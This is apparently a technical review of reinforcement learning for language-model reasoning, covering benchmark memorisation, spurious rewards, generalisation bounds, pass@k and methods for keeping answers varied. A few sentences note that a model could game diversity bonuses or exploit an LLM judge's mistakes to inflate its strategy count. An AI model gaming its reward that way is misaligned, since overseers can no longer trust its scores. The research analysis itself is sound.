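Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested whether Qwen2.5 had seen the MATH-500 benchmark by giving it the first 60% of each problem and letting it continue. If a problem is cut off after "Find the smallest positive integer that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by", even a good mathematician who had never seen it could not know which number comes next. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 273 of the 500 problems (54.6%), while Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed 19 (3.8%).

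They also wrote RandomCalculation, which generates new arithmetic problems of any required length and difficulty, so no model could have seen them in pretraining. On these problems, only accurate rewards, not random or wrong ones, produced steady improvement, and they took the model beyond what it could do before training. The result therefore supports reinforcement learning even though it counts against the benchmark, because accurate rewards still helped when the model had no answers to recall.

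However, novelty isn't the only difference between long sums and competition problems. Random rewards may bring out a habit that helps with competition problems, such as setting out the working in a certain way, but doesn't help with sums. The partial-prompt test shows that Qwen2.5 had memorised much of MATH-500, but not how much of the 21.4-point gain came from memorisation.

### Other explanations for the random-reward gain

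One rival explanation is clipping, the limit that GRPO places on each update. If clipping stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has risen or fallen by a fifth, a token at 2% can gain only 0.4 percentage points before the limit applies. A token at 90% would have to reach 108%, so the limit never restrains its rise. Even with random rewards, the model could therefore drift towards what it already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning written like computer code, which may help it on mathematics.

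*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. It also argues against contamination, noting that its training datasets are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But a model's training data can include web pages that contain the same problems, even if the datasets themselves are not listed. The partial-prompt test also uses benchmark problems, which could have been in Qwen2.5-Math's training data even if the problems used for reinforcement learning were not.

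*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on strings of random tokens instead of mathematics problems, with a coin toss as the reward. One condition placed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem before the tokens, and the other used the tokens alone. After 500 steps, accuracy differed sharply between the two conditions, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The study's explanation is that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. Because the training contained no problems, it couldn't reinforce recalled answers to them, though the model could still recall answers during the test.

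*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are also compatible, since random updates could strengthen whatever a model already does with a mathematics prompt, and Qwen2.5 already recalls some answers on MATH-500.

### Tracing recall to particular layers

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* looked for this memory inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B by comparing the original model with a version trained on spurious rewards (random, incorrect, or based only on format). The researchers focused on questions from MATH-500 and another benchmark, MinervaMath, that the model answered incorrectly before this training and correctly after it.

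Their first measurement was perplexity, which expresses how unexpected a model finds a text:

$$\text{PPL}(Y\mid X)=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid X,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $X$ is the question and $Y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens. The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token of the answer a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of one tenth.

The researchers tracked perplexity during a training run that rewarded wrong answers. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the answers fell while that of the full text, including the question, rose, so the model was getting better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the text as a whole. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark that the researchers treat as free of contamination, answer perplexity stayed high. Rewarding wrong answers can't teach a model the right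 ones, so the fall on MATH-500 is hard to explain unless the model had already stored them.

To find where the recall takes place, the researchers copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy carried over. The amount stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped abruptly at layer 21. This alone doesn't identify a specific layer, but other measurements pointed to the same region. For example, the model's processing of recalled answers diverged fastest from its processing of ordinary ones between layers 18 and 20. The researchers conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall and that later layers adapt to the signal.

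In one example, the model answered a MATH-500 question twice, giving the correct answer, 4, once and 3 the other time. In both attempts, later layers pushed towards 4, but in the failed one the earlier signal from layer 19 was weaker. On this account, the model has the answer stored in both cases but retrieves it in only one.

A more direct test put the original weights back into some layers of the trained model. These are the results on the selected questions.

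| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on spurious rewards | 98% | 88% |
| Same, layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |
| Same, layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Original model | 78% | 50% |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath, but did not change accuracy on LiveMathBench. These layers therefore account for only about half of the gains on the contaminated questions.

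The original model's 78% is surprisingly high, given that the researchers chose questions it had got wrong. It can presumably answer many of them on another attempt, so some of the apparent gain from training comes from choosing questions it had failed by chance.

The last experiment was an audit in which a classifier used the activations at layer 19 to estimate whether the model was about to recall an answer. If the estimate was high enough, the researchers halved the activity of 50 neurons in that layer. The classifier flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer, and accuracy on the 128 fell from 100% to 85.2%, a loss of 19 questions. It flagged none of the 230 questions in three newer benchmarks. In a fourth, it flagged three of 100 questions, and accuracy fell by one percentage point.

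Without an alarm, nothing changes and the score must stay the same, so the informative result is the absence of alarms. On MATH-500, the model still answered at least 60 of the 79 suspicious questions correctly. Either it could reach those answers another way, or the intervention was too weak to block recall. The model had answered all 79 correctly before the intervention, so any disturbance could only lower its score on them.

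Recall doesn't explain every gain from spurious rewards. Accuracy on LiveMathBench also rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the reward was correct, wrong or random. The researchers attribute this to a better answer format and to abilities the model already had.

The recalled answers came from pretraining. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to retrieve them, even when the reward contained no information about the answers. In the 32-token run by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, the model found answers by guessing and memorised them during reinforcement learning.

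### The oracle performance gap

Even a benchmark with no contamination may reveal little about generalisation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, examined this by training on the test. They used GRPO to train one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another, the "oracle", on its test problems. They then tested both on the test problems. The oracle performance gap is the difference between their accuracies as a share of the oracle's:

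$$\text{OPG}=\frac{P_{\text{oracle}}-P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{oracle}}}$$

On GSM8K, the oracle version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.87% and the ordinary version 91.72%, a relative difference of 0.16%. The other benchmarks gave similar results.

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training problems | Trained on test problems | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05% |
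| GSM8K | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler (harder competition problems) | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (medical examinations) | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53% |

Gaps were also small for a Llama model, for another reinforcement learning algorithm and on three benchmarks outside mathematics.

A gap near zero has two possible explanations. The model may have learned as much from the training problems as it could have from the test problems, which would be good generalisation within a distribution. Or the test may require so little beyond the starting model's abilities that seeing it in advance doesn't help. HeadQA fits the first explanation, because training on the training problems raised the score by 23 points, about 98% of the oracle's gain. GSM8K fits the second better, because the starting model already solved 88% of it. Chen and colleagues favour the second explanation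 in general and conclude that a test of unseen problems no longer separates good methods from bad ones.

The oracle results also provide some evidence against simple memorisation. The oracle trained on the MATH test problems for up to five passes but still failed on 26% of them. If GRPO had been storing the answers, the score should have been much higher. But GRPO can store only answers that the model first guesses, so training on the test helps it less than the word "oracle" suggests.

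Supervised fine-tuning produced much larger gaps, up to 36% on DeepScaler. But it is a poor standard of comparison, because fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH test problems lowered its score on those same problems from 68.8% to 64.2%.

### Harder, more distant and rewritten problems

Chen and colleagues then looked for failures that don't show up in the benchmark averages. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sort MATH problems into five levels of difficulty, and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each level. The five copies' average scores across all levels ranged from 78.6% to 80.1%. They differed more on the hardest level, where the copy trained on that level scored 64%, nine points above the average of the other four.

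That comparison used the training problems, so the specialist had practised on the very questions it answered. A second test used new problems.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Level 5, training problems | Level 5, new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| Trained on level 1 | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| Trained on level 5 | 64.0% | 52.5% |

Training on the hardest problems raised scores by 12 points on those problems and by 2.5 points on new problems of the same difficulty level. This looks like memorisation, and a benchmark average would not show it. However, the rounding of the scores suggests that each level had only 40 new problems. A gain of 2.5 points would then be one problem, and the real gain could be several times larger.

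The smaller, 3-billion-parameter version benefited more. On new level-5 problems, it scored 22.5% before training, 32.5% after training on level 1 and 47.5% after training on level 4 or 5. Chen and colleagues conclude that skills learned on hard problems carry over to easy ones more than the other way round. Ran-Milo and colleagues, however, found that a model learned poorly from hard problems alone. Both results may hold, since a model can learn from hard problems only if it sometimes solves them.

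For the next test, the researchers collected 44,785 problems and used a text-comparison model to place similar ones close together. They trained on 2,000 closely related problems, sorted the rest into five groups by their distance from the training set, and drew 80 test problems from each group. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the untrained model, in percentage points.

| Model | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
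|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

In the preprint of the same work, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported a much steeper fall in the gain, from +17.5 points on the nearest problems to −2.5 on the farthest. Most of the fall came between the first group of problems and the second, where the gain was only 0.75 points. The published version replaced those figures.

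In a group of 80 problems, a loss of 2.5 points is two problems. If the trained and untrained models get different results on 16 of the 80, the difference has a standard error of four problems, or five points, so the table doesn't establish that training did any harm on distant problems. The evidence that gains shrink with distance is stronger. If distance made no difference, five independent gains would fall in exactly this order only one time in 120, and both models show the same order (though they share their test problems). The distances measure how similar the texts are, and problems with similar texts may still need different methods.

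In the last of these tests, Gemini rewrote MATH problems so that each stated a false rule and required the solver to use it. For example, the usual way to count the divisors of 12, which is $2^2\times3^1$, is to add one to each exponent and multiply the results, giving $3\times2=6$. One altered problem required adding the results instead, so the correct answer was 5, but the model multiplied and answered 6.

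After reinforcement learning on MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on altered ones, while the smaller model scored 64.2% and 36.0%. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 95% of them solvable, so faulty problems explain little of the drop.

This result is weaker evidence than Chen and colleagues claim. They take it as definitive evidence that the model recites what it knows and doesn't reason, but the test included no score for the models before reinforcement learning. The habit of applying the usual rule may therefore come entirely from pretraining, where that rule appears many times. An unfamiliar rule can also make a problem harder even for a solver who follows it. Also marking the answers by the old rule, as Lin and colleagues did in the card game, would help to separate these explanations.

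### The same question in other words

Rewording a problem without changing its answer is a stricter test than altering a rule, which does change the answer. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) does this with questions about people standing in a line. The prompt lists facts such as "Ann is in front of Ben" and "Ben is in front of Cal" in a random order, and asks whether one person is in front of another. The reworded version states some of the facts from the other person's side ("Ben is behind Ann") and shuffles the list again. Lines range from four people to 1,024.

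They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on 600 such problems. The training included reworded versions of every problem and used other relations, such as taller and shorter, but no words for positions in a line. They then tested the model on "in front of" and "behind". They also asked each original question a second time, unchanged, to measure how often the model gave the same answer twice.

| Model | Correct, original | Correct, reworded | Same answer when repeated | Same answer when reworded |
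|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 53.3% | 64.8% | 57.3% |
| GRPO, first run | 81.2% | 75.1% | 93.7% | 73.3% |
| GRPO, second run | 78.1% | 76.7% | 89.2% | 67.3% |

The rise in accuracy is real transfer to words left out of training. Over 12 other unseen relations, accuracy on the original wording rose from 61.4% to 87.6%, and agreement between the two wordings rose from 60.0% to 83.5%. Supervised fine-tuning reached 100% on its training relations but hardly improved on "in front of" and "behind", though it used different data and a different budget.

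In the first run, the model's consistency on identical questions rose by 29 points, but its consistency across wordings rose by only 16. Before training, the model often answered the same question differently, so a different answer to a reworded question was little evidence that the wording mattered. After training, it nearly always repeated its answer to the same text, but it changed its answer to more than a quarter of the reworded questions. The remaining mistakes depend much more on wording than on chance. Jiang and Zhai don't attribute all of the difference to wording, because they repeated only the original questions, and answers to the reworded ones might vary more when repeated.

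The average also hides a failure on long lines. Training used lines of at most 128 people. On lines of 256 or more, the first run's answers to the two wordings agreed no more often than expected by chance, given how often it said yes or no overall. Length alone doesn't make the logic harder, because every question is about the two people at the ends of the line, and a single fact about one of them settles it.

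All of this learning came from very few updates. With yes-or-no questions and four samples per prompt, only 28 of the 600 training steps in the first run contained a group with both right and wrong answers, and the rest produced no update. The researchers had added a bonus for giving the same answer to every wording, but it had no effect because advantages came from comparing answers to one wording at a time, and the bonus never changed which of those answers ranked higher. A corrected version improved agreement by 1.8 points in one run and 0.2 in another, no more than the usual variation between runs.

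### What a guarantee can cover

Each of these tests is a sample, and a sample can find failures but can't exclude them. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, instead prove a minimum for a model's average accuracy on new problems. Their bound depends on how briefly one can describe what training changed. For a reward of 0 or 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

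$$R\;\ge\;\hat R-\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $R$ is the expected accuracy on new problems, and $\hat R$ is the accuracy on $m$ training problems with $n$ sampled answers each. $C$ is the length in bits of a complete description of the change to the model. A short description cannot contain thousands of separate answers, so good training accuracy must come from something that also works on other problems of the same kind.

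Ordinary training changes far too many numbers for this to be useful. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model normally and used it to train a second copy in which only 3,984 numbers could change. They then rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. The compressed copies kept between 84% and 97% of the first model's accuracy.

For mathematics, the description took 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte, and there were 456,285 training problems. With 64 answers per problem and $\delta=0.05$, the formula subtracts 8.6 percentage points. Estimating the training accuracy from a sample of 4,096 problems adds another 2.2 points to the deduction. If the description were a thousand times as long, the 8.6-point deduction would grow to more than 270 points, making the guarantee worthless.

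The researchers' bounds for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries lie 9 to 51 points above the accuracy of the model before training and 6 to 11 points below that of the compressed copy. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can find changes that work beyond the training problems. In mathematics, the update contains about one sixtieth of a bit per problem, so it can't be a lookup table of answers.

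It could still be a short instruction to recall answers that the starting model had already stored. The proof assumes that the training problems did not influence the starting model. If pretraining included them, accuracy on them would overstate accuracy on new problems, and the bound would no longer follow. This could have happened, because the mathematics problems come from a public 2024 collection and the starting model dates from 2026.

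The bound also holds only for new problems drawn from the same distribution as the training set. For a different distribution $Q$, Zhu and colleagues prove a second bound, which requires problems from $Q$ that a checker can mark. This bound doesn't depend on description length, because the training never used those problems. It is in effect an ordinary test score minus a safety margin, which is 2.4 points with 4,096 problems and 64 answers to each. It therefore gives no guarantee of performance under a shift that nobody has tested.

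## Rewarding varied answers: keeping several solutions alive during training

In the path-finding task, researchers could count how many correct paths a model had lost. For large language models, most of the evidence of lost solutions comes from pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts at each. In one of the researchers' own training runs, pass@1 on the training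 problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

They also raised the trained model's temperature until its answers had as much entropy as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still did better, so less random word choice explains only part of the loss. A weak KL penalty preserved alternative paths in the graph task, but here it left pass@1 about the same and greatly lowered pass@128.

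Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but adds no new kinds of reasoning. In their conference slides, they report the same pattern in Magistral-Medium, a stronger model from 2025, and limit the claim to current open-source training.

### How real is the crossover?

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 12% of the problems within 128 attempts and 64% within 1,024. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a chosen share of the model's answers to it are correct.

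Lucky guesses can't fully explain the crossover, because it also appeared in programming, where a guess would have to pass every test. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning for the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used a language model to check the working and counted an attempt only if the working and the answer were correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024. The check also required complete working, so a base model that skips steps could lose credit for sound solutions. They prove that GRPO favours correct working on average if correct working leads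 to the right answer more often than flawed working does. That condition fails when a model can recall the answer regardless of its working.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether the crossovers could be due to chance. Neighbouring points on a pass@k curve come from the same samples, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang counted a crossover only if a model led significantly at some small $k$ and trailed significantly at a larger one. At ordinary token limits, only one of nine public models narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for the number of tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models as evidence.

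The token limit affected whether the curves crossed. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model reached the limit before finishing 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for its trained version, and the curves did not cross. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, they crossed on the same problems. Yang then used the longer limit on 1,060 new competition problems. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at between 11 and 63 attempts, but two 7-billion-parameter models showed no significant loss.

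Yang also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with four GRPO settings. All four versions fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, while a version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout. The crossover therefore occurs in some small models but does not hold generally.

Where training lowered the chance of solving a problem within many attempts, a few problems caused the drop. In one case, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none, so its average accuracy on the pair rose from 11% to 41%. But with 32 attempts at each problem, the base model would have a 97.5% chance of solving each one at least once, while the trained model would solve only the first, if its chance on the second is zero.

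Between 2% and 3% of the problems the base model could solve became locked in this way. On these problems, the trained model nearly always completed its answer but kept giving the same wrong one. Most stayed unsolved even when Yang gave the model up to 4,096 tokens of correct working to start from. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also traces the loss to problems the base model solves only occasionally.

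### Lost variety spreads to unsolved questions

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. If training on one question had no effect on others, the model would therefore keep answering its unsolved questions just as the base model does.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) checked this in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They recorded every answer sampled during training, then sampled the same number from the base model. The model being trained with reinforcement learning solved more of the training questions at first, but the base model eventually solved more in total. The model being trained also produced fewer different answers to questions it had not yet solved.

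The second comparison is imperfect because the two models had different sets of unsolved questions. The first comparison doesn't have this problem, and its result is hard to explain unless training on solved questions also makes the answers to other questions less varied. Song and colleagues call this effect a transfer of diversity degradation.

The same thing could happen on test problems. A model gets no reward on an unsolved training question or on a test problem, so training changes its answers to both only through parameters shared with other questions. If it learns to settle on one answer because that answer was right in training, it may do the same on a new problem where its first idea is wrong.

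### A bonus for rare answers and a penalty for repeats

Song and colleagues tried two remedies, both based on final answers. Even with many samples, the base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, so a trainer can easily count them. The first remedy is a bonus for rarity:

$$b(x,a)=\min\Big\{1,\sqrt{1/N(x,a)}\Big\}$$

Here $N(x,a)$ is the number of times training has sampled answer $a$ to question $x$. The trainer multiplies the bonus by a small constant, 0.1 or 0.2, and adds it to the advantage. The resulting update skips the tokens of the final answer, so the model can't learn to get the bonus by putting an unusual number after its normal reasoning.

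In this form, the bonus helped on training questions but not reliably on test questions. The researchers suspect that it encourages the model to repeat answers already known to be wrong too often. They subtracted 0.5 from it, so that only answers seen fewer than four times earn a positive bonus. On an easier training set they subtracted 1, which leaves only a penalty that grows with repetition. They also dropped the bonus whenever every answer in a group was correct.

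The second remedy ignores history. Each answer in a group of $n$ receives a penalty of $1/n$ for every other answer identical to it.

Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers to the earlier question about arranging the letters of LEVEL, whose correct answer is 30. The total counts include this group of answers.

| Answer | Times in this group | Times so far | Rarity bonus | Bonus minus 0.5 | Repeat penalty |
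|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5 | 25 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 60 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 0 |

Under ordinary GRPO, the model would learn nothing from this group, whereas both remedies push it away from 120. If one of the eight answers had been 30, its advantage of +2.65 would have far outweighed a bonus of at most 0.1.

The rarity bonus resembles elimination in the clothing game, but the trainer keeps the count without showing it to the model, so the model doesn't learn to rule out failed answers on a new problem. A model could also exploit either remedy, earning the rarity bonus by giving the same rare answer eight times or avoiding the repeat penalty by giving the same eight wrong answers in every pass.

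The researchers tested both on MATH-500, AIME and AMC problems. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@32 at the end of training, in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Model and training set | GRPO | Rarity bonus | Repeat penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 21.5 / 39.5 | 22.8 / 41.7 | 23.8 / 42.6 |
| Llama, DAPO (harder) | 19.6 / 36.2 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 22.7 / 41.0 |
| Qwen, MATH | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 38.2 / 61.0 |
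| Qwen, DAPO (harder) | 39.9 / 58.0 | 41.9 / 58.9 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

The repeat penalty gave the best pass@32 in every row, by 1.4 to 4.8 points over GRPO. It slowed the loss of variety but didn't stop it. For Llama on MATH, pass@32 fell from a peak of 46.7% to 42.6% with the penalty, and from 46.5% to 39.5% without it.

In another comparison, the penalty raised the number of different answers per group of eight from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved questions, where the model still needed other answers. On solved questions, the number stayed at about 2.3.

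### Poly-EPO: scoring a set of solutions

Counting final answers does not distinguish between methods. One can also solve the LEVEL problem by placing the V in any of five positions and then choosing two of the other four for the Ls, which can be done in six ways. This again gives 30, so the solution is penalised as a repeat of the usual one, even though its method may be the one that works when the problem changes.

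Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, reward variety in methods instead. A second language model groups the sampled solutions by strategy, and the trainer forms every possible set of $n$ solutions from the group. Each set earns the product of its accuracy and its variety:

$$f=\frac{\text{correct solutions}}{n}\times\frac{\text{different strategies}}{n}$$

A solution's credit is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets. Suppose a model samples four solutions and the trainer forms sets of three. The first three solutions are correct and share one strategy.

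| Fourth solution | Its credit | Credit of each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, new strategy | +0.083 | −0.028 |
| Wrong, new strategy | +0.028 | −0.009 |
| Wrong, same strategy | −0.028 | +0.009 |

In the second row, the only wrong solution gains credit and the correct ones lose a little. GRPO would give a wrong fourth solution an advantage of −1.73 regardless of its strategy, and would make no update if all four were correct. Poly-EPO can therefore preserve an unsuccessful approach until the model learns to carry it out. But if every solution in the group is wrong, every set scores zero and the model learns nothing from Poly-EPO, whereas the remedies based on final answers still have an effect.

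Orney and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 53,000 mathematics problems. On new competition problems and Minerva, Poly-EPO improved pass@k by up to 20%. The base model overtook GRPO with as few as 32 attempts, and also overtook a version of GRPO with an added bonus for rare strategies. Majority-vote accuracy was equal or better with Poly-EPO, so the extra variety helped even without a checker to pick out the correct answer.

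The same language model judge rewarded different strategies during training and counted them afterwards, so the trained model could raise that count by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The researchers acknowledge this risk. The pass@k scores are better evidence because they don't depend on the judge.

On two synthetic tasks, GRPO settled on a single successful strategy, while Poly-EPO found more than five times as many. One task was to find a point on a curve such as $y=x^2+3x+7$. Every different point counted as a strategy, so a model could produce many strategies with one method by choosing a different $x$ each time. The other task was to multiply numbers by splitting them up in different ways, which is closer to the usual meaning of "strategy".

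### Preserving entropy token by token

Petrenko and colleagues control variety token by token. Their REPO-R method multiplies a token's advantage by $1-\zeta\log\pi$ in a successful answer and by $1+\zeta\log\pi$ in a failed one, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. With $\zeta=0.05$, a token with a 1% chance gets 23% more credit for a success and 23% less blame for a failure. The credit or blame for a token with a 90% chance hardly changes. After each round of training, the program adjusts $\zeta$ to bring entropy back to its starting level.

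Their other method, ADAPO, adjusts the clipping limit depending on whether entropy is too high or too low. A token with a probability of 2% can rise to at most 2.4% to 2.64% in one update, depending on the current limit.

They trained Qwen3 models on 90 tasks from AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. The table gives the percentage of new tasks completed, averaged over three runs. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit. RLOO is a form of REINFORCE that uses each batch of answers for only one update.

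| Method | 8B, normal tasks | 8B, harder tasks | 32B, normal tasks | 32B, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46 | 21 | 67 | 46 |
| GRPO with REPO-R | 49 | 25 | 73 | 54 |
| DAPO | 51 | 28 | 73 | 52 |
| DAPO with ADAPO | 53 | 30 | 78 | 58 |
| RLOO | 53 | 32 | 77 | 61 |

Both methods improved on the algorithms they modify, but RLOO did about as well or better with no entropy control. Much of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding repeated updates on old answers. On AIME, the scores were closer, and more entropy did not always help. Under DAPO, the larger model's entropy rose to six times its starting level, and the model solved 43% of the 2024 problems, compared with 51% under GRPO.

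A software fault caused some of the collapse. Common training programs round log-probabilities to 16 bits, which makes clipping stop increases in the probability of unlikely tokens too early. When Petrenko and colleagues removed this rounding and trained in a more precise number format, DAPO's entropy on AppWorld rose instead of collapsing.

The methods in this section preserve different things, and each can preserve variety that doesn't help.

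| Method | Keeps varied | Learns when a whole group is wrong | Variety that may not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPO-R and ADAPO | Tokens | No | New wording for the same method |
| Rarity bonus | Final answers over all of training | Yes | New wrong answers |
| Repeat penalty | Final answers within a group | Yes | The same wrong answers in every pass |
| Poly-EPO | Strategies | No | Differences that exist only for the judge |

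### Does variety help when the task changes?

Most of these results measure coverage of problems similar to those in training. Yue and colleagues call MATH-500 their out-of-domain test, but they trained on other competition problems. Song and colleagues trained and tested on school and competition mathematics. Orney and colleagues included AIME 2026, which took place after their base model was released. The model is therefore unlikely to have recalled those answers, but the problems still don't require a different kind of method.

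Exploring more in training doesn't guarantee better test results either. Song and colleagues collected 996 questions that the Llama model had failed in all 512 attempts. During training, the model solved more of these questions with either of their remedies than with GRPO, but training on these questions didn't meaningfully improve its results on the test problems with any method.

Petrenko and colleagues came closest to testing models on a changed task. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, and also in the reverse order. Models first trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while those first trained with DAPO or REPO-R did better. This is good evidence that variety helps a model keep learning. But the models received rewards on the second task, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without retraining.

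A model can also lose this ability before reinforcement learning begins. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter programming model for one to 5.8 passes over the training data. The longest fine-tuning gave the highest pass@1 before GRPO but the lowest peak pass@10 during GRPO, at 48% compared with 81% after one pass. The effect may be much smaller, because with 128 samples per problem instead of 20, the scores after GRPO were 55% and 60%. A second model showed no such decline.

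None of these experiments rewards variety during training and then tests the model, without retraining, on problems that need a different method. Pass@k alone would not be enough for such a test, because it counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, even when nothing can identify the successful one. If only one of four methods solves a changed task, a policy that has kept all four and chooses among them at random still fails on three quarters of its first attempts.

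To do better on the first attempt, a model also has to learn which method suits which problem. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the model that started with both forward and backward solutions learned this, but its training problems rewarded choosing the right method.

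## Agents trained over several attempts: learning to use failure at test time

A policy that has kept several solutions still has to find out which one works. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains language models to do this by learning from their own failures. Its method, LaMer, allows up to three attempts at a task and gives an early attempt credit when a later one succeeds.

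### Three linked attempts

One of their tasks is MineSweeper, on a board of 36 cells with three hidden mines. The model opens one cell at a time. A safe cell may show the number of mines next to it. Opening a mine ends the attempt, and the model wins by opening every safe cell.

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats each attempt separately. Under LaMer, a model that hits a mine in Minesweeper rereads its moves and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do instead. It then retries the same board with the old moves and the reflection in its context. The series ends at the first success or after the third attempt. The model's parameters stay fixed at test time, so any improvement within a series comes from what is in its context. This is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, in which training on many tasks teaches a model how to adapt to each new one.

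A move at step $t$ of attempt $n$ has the return

$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from that move to the end of the same attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the reward of a whole later attempt, and $N$ is the number of attempts. The discount $\gamma$ reduces the credit a move gets for a later attempt's reward, once for each attempt of delay. Jiang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.6 and gave a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure.

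Suppose the first attempt fails and the second succeeds. If we ignore the separate discount between moves within an attempt, each move in the successful attempt has a return of 10. Each move in the failed attempt has a return of $0+0.6\times10=6$, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would give it 0. If two attempts fail before the third succeeds, the returns are 3.6, 6 and 10. Each reflection receives the reward of the attempt that follows it, so training also improves the reflections.

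### The same number of attempts in training

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with ordinary reinforcement learning, which sampled 24 separate attempts at each task per update, and with LaMer, which sampled eight series of up to three linked attempts. Both methods used GiGPO, a variant of GRPO for tasks with many turns. Besides MineSweeper, the tasks included Sokoban and Webshop, a simulated online shop where the model has to buy a product that fits a description. The table gives success rates as percentages.

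| Task | Ordinary, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | Ordinary with memory, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

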